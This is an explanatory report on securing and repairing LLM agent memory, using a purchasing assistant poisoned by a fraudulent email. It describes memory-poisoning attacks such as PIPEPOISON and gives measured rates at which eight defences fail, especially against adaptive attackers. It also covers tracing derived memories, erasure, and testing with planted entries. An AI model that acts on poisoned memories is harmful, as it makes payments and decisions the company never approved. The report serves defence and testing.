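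Destroying the key to the email does not remove the assistant's note and summary. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) measured how much survives this way. They inserted 71 secrets, such as door codes, into the LoCoMo conversations and had a small open model write summaries and facts. They then deleted the messages that contained the secrets and simulated an attacker who had every file and all current keys.

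After ordinary deletion, the attacker recovered 70 of the 71 secrets. When each entry had its own key, the attacker still recovered 67, because the model had copied those secrets into other entries. Using one key per person would fail in the same way whenever a summary containing the secret was encrypted under a different key.

Deleting an entry through a product's own controls may also leave copies. In a small test with Mem0, Ameur and colleagues asked the system to delete all memories about three secrets. No active memory mentioned the secrets afterwards, but all three were still in Mem0's files because its history database keeps the text of deleted memories.

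Their own system, LinEra, makes the key of each derived memory depend on the keys of everything the model had read when writing it. In simplified form, the key of a memory $d$ with sources $s_1, \dots, s_m$ is

$$k_d = H(k_{s_1} \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, k_{s_m} \,\|\, r_d)$$

where $r_d$ is a secret value belonging to that memory alone. Nobody can calculate $k_d$ without all the source keys. Destroying the key to the bookkeeper's email therefore makes the note, the summary and anything written from them unreadable, even if the company never finds them. The attacker recovered none of the 71 secrets from LinEra.

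The method also destroys harmless memories. A memory written from $f$ messages survives only if the company erases none of them. If it erases a random share $p$ of all messages, the chance of survival is about

$$(1-p)^f$$

If 1% of messages are erased, a memory written from four messages has a 4% chance of being lost, and one written from 180 has an 84% chance. In the experiment, erasing 1% of messages destroyed 3.8% of derived memories when the model read four messages at a time, and 73.0% when it summarised whole sessions with earlier summaries in its context.

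The lost memories could mostly be replaced. When the memories were session summaries, a score for how closely answers matched the correct ones fell from 27.8 to 13.8 after the erasure. It rose to 27.9 after the model summarised the affected sessions again without the erased messages. A company that expects erasure requests should therefore write memories from short stretches of conversation and keep the original conversations so that it can rebuild the memories.

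LinEra cannot erase copies someone made earlier, or the same fact in a different message. If the bookkeeper mentioned the operation in two emails, the company has to find both.

### Why deleting the visible note is not enough

On day 41 the manager learns that the account number was false and deletes the assistant's note about it. By then, the email has affected five later entries. Each arrow in this graph runs from a source to an entry the assistant wrote from it.

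```
rule (day 1)  --> week-one summary --> supplier profile
email (day 3) --> week-one summary
email (day 3) --> account note --> payment record --> saved procedure
```

Deleting only the note leaves the number in the summary, profile, payment record and procedure. The next time the assistant pays this supplier, it may follow the saved procedure. It may also write a new account note from the profile.

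Most memory systems keep using entries derived from a source after that source is deleted or corrected. In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) deleted or corrected source entries in six systems, including Mem0, A-MEM and Zep, and also tested changes to the tools that stored procedures rely on. Between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected entries stayed available, and more than 92% of later actions used outdated information. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes a study of agents that learned new skills from old ones. Removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance, and also removing the skills learned from them recovered more, but not all of it.

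### Repairing the purchasing assistant

The company should first stop the assistant from making payments and saving memories. It can then repair the store in six steps.

1. **Find the source.** Follow the note's link to the log, and search for the earliest entry that contains the account number. This leads to the day-3 email. Check what else the email supplied, since a new telephone number in it could also belong to the fraudster.
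2. **Trace every derived entry.** List each entry the assistant wrote with the email in its context, then each entry it wrote from those. A text search for the number would miss a remark such as "this supplier recently changed banks".
3. **Quarantine them together.** Make all five entries unavailable to the agent, but keep copies for the investigation. The log keeps its original record of the payment, because the payment did happen.
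4. **Rebuild from the log without the email.** Write a new week-one summary from the manager's rule and the other genuine messages, then a new profile. Take the account number from the supplier register after somebody has phoned the supplier on a known number.
5. **Review what the agent did.** Use the log to find every action since day 3 that relied on a quarantined entry. Ask the bank to recall the 1,800 euros, look for other payments to the account, and warn anyone who received the number from the assistant.
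6. **Stop the number from returning.** Add a correction to the log that marks the number as false, and exclude the email from future summaries. The email is still in the company's mailbox, so the assistant could otherwise read it and save it again.

Quarantine has to come before rebuilding because the agent could otherwise use a false entry during the repair. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, withdrawing everything first roughly doubled the repair time but kept the agent from using any false entries in the meantime.

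Restoring a backup from day 2 would be quicker, but it would lose everything genuine that the assistant had learned since. A backup can also bring back information that the company has erased. The survey therefore requires a restored memory to obey current rules. Let $L(M_{t_0})$ be the memory available to the agent at the earlier time $t_0$, and let $P_t$ remove whatever the company has erased or restricted by the present time $t$. The restored memory must then satisfy

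$$L(\text{rollback}(M_t, t_0)) = P_t\big(L(M_{t_0})\big)$$

If the company restores a day-20 backup after the bookkeeper's request, it must leave out the details of the operation and apply the correction about the account number.

### How complete the trace must be

Tracing works only if the system recorded what each entry came from. When Zhao and colleagues randomly removed 1% of these links, 17.7% of affected entries stayed in use after the repair, and when they removed 5%, 61.8% did. One missing link can hide a whole branch of entries. That would happen here if the system had not recorded that the payment relied on the account note.

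Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, found that a much less complete record could be enough. In their simulated store, only about a quarter of the entries derived from a corrected fact were wrong. A derived entry may still be right because it has other good support or because the correction doesn't affect it. They asked a model to record only the sources that materially supported each conclusion. These links reached about half of all derived entries in the longest chains, but 95% to 100% of the wrong ones. Random links of the same number and accuracy reached about two-thirds of the wrong ones.

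Zhao and colleagues counted every descendant as affected, while Chae and colleagues counted only those with wrong answers. Their entries were also yes-or-no conclusions from fixed rules, and the errors did not come from an attacker trying to influence which sources a model records. For erasure, even a correct summary must be deleted if it mentions the bookkeeper's operation. A company should therefore quarantine everything on the full trace and use the narrower test only to decide what it can safely release.

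### Measured results on repair

Researchers have published few measurements of recovery. *Always-On Agents*, a June 2026 survey, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined, and no figures for recovery success or cost in any of them. Several studies that do give figures appeared around the same time or later.

In the MemSecBench tests, Chen and colleagues asked agents in general terms to repair their own poisoned memories, without saying which entry was false. On average, the agents removed or neutralised the poison in 86.3% of cases, but kept all the required good memories in only 62.5%. They managed both in 56.1%. Results varied widely between agents. With A-MEM and GPT-5.5, OpenClaw succeeded in 93% of cases and HERMES in 24%.

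In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested repair after the false entries had been identified. Their method traces which claims, plans and tool calls depended on those entries, then reruns only the steps that the final answer needs. They tested it with GPT-4o on 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support. The next table gives the share of answers corrected and how often the error came back when the agent repeated the last request with its repaired memory. It also gives the share of all cases that passed both tests, calculated from the first two figures.

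| Method | Corrected | Error returned | Corrected and stayed correct | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rerun only the necessary steps** | 85.3% | 26.6% | 63% | 5.7 |
| **Rerun every step that can be rerun** | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78% | 24.0 |
| **Let a model judge what to repair** | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68% | 9.8 |
| **Clear the whole memory** | 40.7% | 19.7% | 33% | 4.0 |
| **Delete the memories the agent had retrieved** | 34.0% | 43.1% | 19% | 4.1 |

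Rerunning only the necessary steps gives the best immediate result, but relying on a model's judgement does slightly better after counting errors that return. Rerunning everything does best, but it takes about four times as many model calls as rerunning only the necessary steps. The extra calls are worth making for a payment system.

The selective method barely tested the quarantine of derived memories. It keeps a derived memory that traces back to at least one source nobody has identified as faulty, even if that source supports only part of the content. As a result, it kept 141 of 143 candidates in use and quarantined none. It would probably keep the week-one summary because of the manager's rule, even though the summary also contains the false number.

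Rebuilding a small store from scratch avoids that decision. At the prices used earlier, extracting memories again from the assistant's first 40 days would cost less than ten cents. The company could also skip the rebuild and let the agent read the remaining originals. *When Evidence Changes* (Chu, 2026) compared these options on hospital records after a document was withdrawn or replaced. Repairing only the affected memories used 5 to 10 times fewer tokens than rebuilding them all. But on short records, every memory system cost at least twice as much overall as rereading the current documents. Reading only the permitted documents was still cheapest with records of about 10,000 tokens.

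### When only summaries remain

Suppose the company kept no log, and its only account of the first week is a summary that gives the approval rule, the delivery terms and the new account number. The manager can delete the number but can't tell from the summary whether the approval rule or the delivery terms also came from the fraudster's email.

*memorywire* (2026), a proposal for a common format for memory operations, reports a recovery test with 30 planted entries. Some of these entries placed a harmful instruction inside a genuine memory. No automatic method removed the instruction without also destroying the genuine content, so the proposal sends such entries to a person for review. Across the whole set, detectors that look for suspicious wording did hardly better than no repair.

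Even when the links between memories are complete, deleting a source can leave little to rebuild from. On one of Zhao and colleagues' two benchmarks, attempting every possible repair after a deletion restored only 5.5% of the entries that were candidates for repair. Most of the others needed the deleted material itself.

A company without a log has to look for evidence elsewhere. The mail server may still have the day-3 email, the bank can list the payments, and the supplier can confirm its account and delivery terms. If the summary had already lost the 500-euro figure, the manager would have to state the rule again.

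## Testing whether a memory system can be trusted

The manager learned only on day 41 that the assistant's memory was wrong. A company can look for such faults before it buys a memory system by running an acceptance test, a fixed set of trials with pass marks it sets in advance. The company needs a copy of the agent with the same model, instructions and memory settings it will have at work, along with imitation mail and payment tools that record what the agent tries to do without doing it. The test below combines methods that researchers have used separately, and nobody has validated the combination.

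### Planted rules and facts

The tester writes a list of facts, such as a delivery address, and a list of prohibitions, such as the 500-euro rule. Each appears once, in an early message. The agent then works through ordinary material. After one, three and ten compactions, the tester checks whether every rule is still in the text the agent will read, with its figure and conditions, and whether the agent obeys it. Both checks are necessary because an agent can obey a lost rule by luck or break one it still has.

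A task that tests whether an agent remembers a rule must not mention the rule. *DolphinBench* (Rathi, Yadav and Singh, 2026), a benchmark from the memory company Mem0, points out that asking which messaging platform a team uses reveals that there is a fact to look up. Telling the agent to post an update in the team's channel gives no such hint. The purchasing assistant should therefore be tested with "pay this invoice" rather than "what is the approval limit?"

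Each task also needs controls. Rathi and colleagues kept a task only if an agent succeeded twice when it had the relevant messages and failed twice without them. Wang and colleagues, who measured how compaction loses constraints, used similar controls to calculate what they call effective retention:

$$ER = \frac{c_{\text{compacted}} - c_{\text{no rule}}}{c_{\text{restated}} - c_{\text{no rule}}}$$

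Each $c$ is the share of trials in which the agent obeys the rule. Suppose the assistant asks before 96% of large payments when the tester restates the rule after compaction, 40% when nobody ever stated it, and 54% after ordinary compaction. Effective retention is $(54 - 40)/(96 - 40) = 25\%$, so ordinary compaction removed three quarters of the rule's effect, even though the agent still asks before more than half of large payments.

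Compaction should run at the threshold the company will use. At Anthropic's default of 150,000 tokens, ten compactions require about 1.5 million tokens of material, which the tester can take from old or invented work. A lower threshold would require less material but make the test too easy, because models keep more rules when they summarise shorter histories. Some of the material should come from outsiders, since *Governance Decay* (2026) describes an attack that gets compaction to delete a legitimate rule. The tester should also correct a few facts partway through, because Zhou and colleagues found that some memory systems return outdated facts.

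### Marked entries in every channel

To test for poisoning, the tester plants harmless false statements, each with a unique invented code. For example, an email might say that the supplier's packing slips carry the code HERON-4172. If that code turns up in the agent's notes, the tester knows which message it came from, even if the agent has reworded the rest.

A separate code goes into each input channel: emails, attachments, web pages, calendar invitations, tool results, pasted text and links that fill in a prompt. If several people share the memory, one of them should plant an entry too. Some entries should arrive just before compaction, and others during a task that the agent is likely to save as a procedure.

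The tester then counts how often the agent stores each code, recalls it during a related task and uses it. Reporting these three rates separately shows which stage needs repair. The agent fails if an entry leads to an action that its channel should not be able to cause. For example, a false account number in an email should never reach the imitation payment tool without the manager's approval. Storing the emailed claim is not itself a failure, since a raw log has to store everything. The tester also runs the tasks with no planted entry to measure how often the agent makes the same mistake unprompted.

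### Sources, alterations and deletions

For the tracing check, the tester picks 100 entries at random from those the agent recalled during the other trials. Someone who did not build the system follows each entry's links back to an original message. A trace fails if a link is missing, if the links end at another summary, or if the original message does not support the entry. Each entry's origin label must also match the channel in the log.

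To test the log, the tester makes several copies and damages each differently: changing one digit in an old entry, removing an entry from the middle, swapping two entries, or removing the newest entry. In another copy, the tester changes an entry and recalculates all the later hashes. The check can detect this last change, or the missing newest entry, only by using a hash that someone outside the company holds. The tester should also run the check on an undamaged copy, because a program that always raises an alarm would otherwise pass.

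The deletion check starts with a message that contains another invented code. After the agent has written notes and summaries from it, the tester deletes the message with the product's own deletion controls. The tester then searches every file, index, history database and backup for the code and for paraphrases of the message. The agent also gets a task that needs the code, which it should complete before the deletion and fail afterward. The controls in *DolphinBench* follow the same logic, though that benchmark does not test deletion.

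### What no failures in 100 trials means

Suppose the purchasing assistant asks for approval in all 100 trials of the 500-euro rule after ten compactions. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^{100}$. The highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^{100} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.03$$

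A perfect score therefore still allows a failure rate of about 3%. If the assistant makes 480 payments a year, all above 500 euros, that would be about 14 payments without approval. For a perfect score, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives the approximate limit. The next table gives the limit for other results.

| Failures | Trials | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 20 | 13.9% |
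| **0** | 100 | 3.0% |
| **1** | 100 | 4.7% |
| **3** | 100 | 7.6% |
| **0** | 300 | 1.0% |
| **0** | 3,000 | 0.1% |

These limits are too low if the trials depend on one another. If the tester builds 20 histories and tries five invoices on each, a summary that has lost the rule may cause all five trials to fail. In the worst case, the 100 trials are equivalent to only 20 independent ones, and the limit is about 14% instead of 3%. Each trial should have its own history where the budget allows.

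Three thousand trials would be expensive and still would not rule out a failure. For the 500-euro rule, the tester should also test the payment program that enforces the limit. The log check needs few repetitions too, because the program gives the same answer every time for the same log. Testing more kinds of alterations is more useful there than running more trials.

### How a good average hides lost prohibitions

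Suppose the tester plants 90 facts and ten prohibitions. After ten compactions, 88 facts and two prohibitions survive:

$$\text{average recall} = \frac{88 + 2}{100} = 90\% \qquad \text{prohibitions kept} = \frac{2}{10} = 20\%$$

A buyer who asks only for 85% average recall would accept this system. It could even lose every prohibition and still score 90% by keeping all the facts. The buyer should set a separate pass mark for prohibitions and list the few rules that the system must keep in every trial.

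Ordinary task scores can hide the same problem, as they did for GPT-5.4 in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*.

### What LoCoMo and LongMemEval leave out

Vendors often cite scores on LoCoMo or LongMemEval to support their products, but neither benchmark includes an attacker. LoCoMo's "adversarial" questions are questions with false premises, according to *RecMem* (2026), which leaves them out of its scores, as several earlier papers did. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an assistant can find information, combine it across sessions, reason about time, notice updates and admit when it does not know. None of its 500 questions involves an outsider trying to change what the assistant does later.

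The benchmarks also do little to test compaction. LoCoMo's conversations average 16,000 tokens (Maharana et al., 2024, *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*), and the standard version of LongMemEval has about 115,000 tokens per question, so neither would trigger compaction at a 150,000-token threshold. LongMemEval's longer version has about 1.5 million tokens, enough for roughly ten compactions, but its question comes only after the last session, so it can't show when a fact disappeared. The scores are still useful evidence about extraction, because systems that extract facts from every exchange do process these conversations.

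A high score may not reflect memory. *We audited LoCoMo* (2026), by Penfield Labs, which sells memory software, points out that most current models can read the entire standard LongMemEval history at once.

### Judges that accept vague answers

Most of these benchmarks use a language model to grade answers. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) reproduces the LoCoMo judge's instructions, which tell the model to grade generously and count an answer as correct "as long as it touches on the same topic" as the reference answer.

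Penfield Labs gave such a judge a deliberately wrong answer to each of LoCoMo's 1,540 questions. The judge caught about 89% of specific errors, such as a wrong name or date, but accepted 62.8% of wrong answers that were vague but on the right topic. Penfield Labs also found that 99 of the reference answers were wrong, so a perfect system would score about 93.6%. Penfield Labs competes with the companies whose scores it criticises, but *LazyMem* (2026) reports that experts found a similar error rate, 19 in 314.

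Vague answers are a particular problem in tests for drift. Suppose half of the planted rules survive exactly and the other half are reduced to vague remarks such as "the manager is careful about spending". A judge that accepts every exact rule and 62.8% of the vague remarks would count 81% of the rules as surviving, though only half did.

A judge can agree closely with human markers and still accept wrong answers. In *REMem* (2026), a judge agreed with a person on 93 of 100 LoCoMo answers, but it accepted five of the 29 answers the person had marked wrong, or about one in six. In *EvalMem* (2026), the judge rarely disagreed with people, and the disagreements involved correct answers that included outdated details, hedged guesses at unanswerable questions, and dates. Judges can also be too strict. *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian benchmark, used two judges, one of which tended to penalise incomplete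 answers while the other tended to accept wrong ones.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to correct for such errors. People mark a sample of the answers, which gives the share of correct answers the judge accepts, $q_1$, and the share of wrong answers it rejects, $q_0$. If the judge accepts a share $\hat{p}$ of all answers, the corrected score is

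$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\hat{p} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

In the example, $\hat{p} = 0.814$, $q_0 = 0.372$ and $q_1 = 1$, so the formula gives $0.186/0.372 = 50\%$, the true figure. A precise estimate needs a large enough sample of human-marked answers. In one example from Lee and colleagues, it takes about 200 to get a confidence interval narrower than ten percentage points.

The sample must also come from the system under test. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a judge could be much better at marking one model's answers than another's. In one comparison, assuming the judge had the same error rates for both models made the better one look worse, with high apparent confidence. A buyer comparing two memory systems should therefore check the judge's accuracy on each.

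A tester can avoid most of these errors by using an exact check instead of a judge wherever possible. For example, a program can search a summary for the figure 500, or check the payment tool's record to see which account the agent tried to pay. Where a judge is necessary, *TWIST* (2026) proposes first testing it on plausible wrong answers and requiring it to reject at least 95% of them.

### PIPEPOISON and attackers who adapt

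Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight defences against an attack called PIPEPOISON in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*. They combined three agent frameworks with four memory systems, including Mem0. Each memory held 1,000 harmless entries, including the correct answers to the test questions. The agent read the attacker's text in the results of an outside tool and later received a related question. An attack succeeded if the agent's answer or actions matched the attacker's aim.

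The researchers prepared the text on their own copies of such systems and never queried the agents they were attacking. The attack succeeded 73.4% of the time on average across the 12 combinations. With no poison, the agents gave the attacker's preferred result in 0.35% of cases. The defence tests used four settings, where the attack succeeded 67% to 73% of the time without a defence.

| Defence | What it does | Attacks that still succeeded |
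|---|---|---|
| **Perplexity filter** | Rejects statistically unusual text | Little change |
| **Llama Guard** | Looks for malicious instructions | 59–63% |
| **Dedicated detector** | Has GPT-5.4 look for attempts to manipulate memory | 51–57% |
| **Security prompt** | Tells the agent to distrust recalled memories | 53–61% |
| **A-MemGuard** | Compares several lines of reasoning | 51–57% |
| **Provenance labels** | Mark memories from tools as untrusted and give them less weight | 51–56% |
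| **Conflict resolution** | Finds and merges contradictory memories | 41–48% |
| **Preference for newer memories** | Ranks older entries lower after 100 further sessions | 49–66% |

No defence brought the attack's success rate below 41%, even though the attacker did not know which defence was in place and got no feedback from it. An attack designed around a particular defence would probably do better than these rates of 41% to 66%.

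Conflict resolution may also work less well in practice than it did here, because each memory already contained the right answer. A company dealing with a new supplier may have no earlier account number to check a false one against. The provenance labels only reduced an entry's weight in the agent's planning, so the result is weak evidence about a monitor like Louck's, which blocks an unconfirmed payment whatever the agent decides.

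A defence that blocks fixed attacks can still fail against attacks adapted to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested two prompt-injection defences that let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks. When the attacks were adapted to the defences, more than 95% succeeded. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) credits Tramèr and colleagues with establishing that researchers must measure a defence against an attacker who knows it and adapts to it.

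An acceptance test can follow this principle using harmless, marked entries. The buyer explains the defence to the tester, who may reword the entries after each failure on a set of practice tasks and then counts successes on new tasks. The test report should state how many attempts or hours the tester had, since a defence that holds for an afternoon may still fail within a month of testing.

### When to repeat the test

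A result applies only to the combination of model, instructions and memory software that the buyer tested. In *DolphinBench*, the HERMES agent with Mem0 completed 70.7% of tasks using GPT-5.6-Luna but 47.8% using MiniMax M3. Mem0 scored highest with HERMES, while a rival, Honcho, scored highest with Claude Code. In the PIPEPOISON tests, the attack's success rate varied by up to ten points depending on the language model.

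Changes to compaction can have equally uneven effects. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* reports that removing the model's earlier reasoning before summarising cut GPT-5.4's score on one benchmark from 0.59 to 0.43, but did not lower Claude Opus 4.6's. The schedule below is a judgement based on such results.

| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| **The model that acts or writes memories** | The whole test, including adaptive attacks |
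| **The agent's instructions, or the compaction prompt or threshold** | Planted rules and facts, and marked entries |
| **The memory software or its search settings** | The whole test |
| **A new tool or input channel** | Marked entries through that channel |
| **The judge model** | Human marking of a sample, then rescoring of saved answers |
| **Nothing that the company knows of** | 30 trials of the most important rules each month, and the whole test once a year |

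The trials are repeated monthly because a provider may change a hosted service without the buyer noticing. If the failure rate has risen to 5%, 30 independent trials have a 79% chance of showing at least one failure. If it has risen to only 1%, the chance is 26%, so a month without failures is weak evidence that the rate hasn't risen. The tester should also change the wording and the codes each time, in case the agent still remembers the last test.
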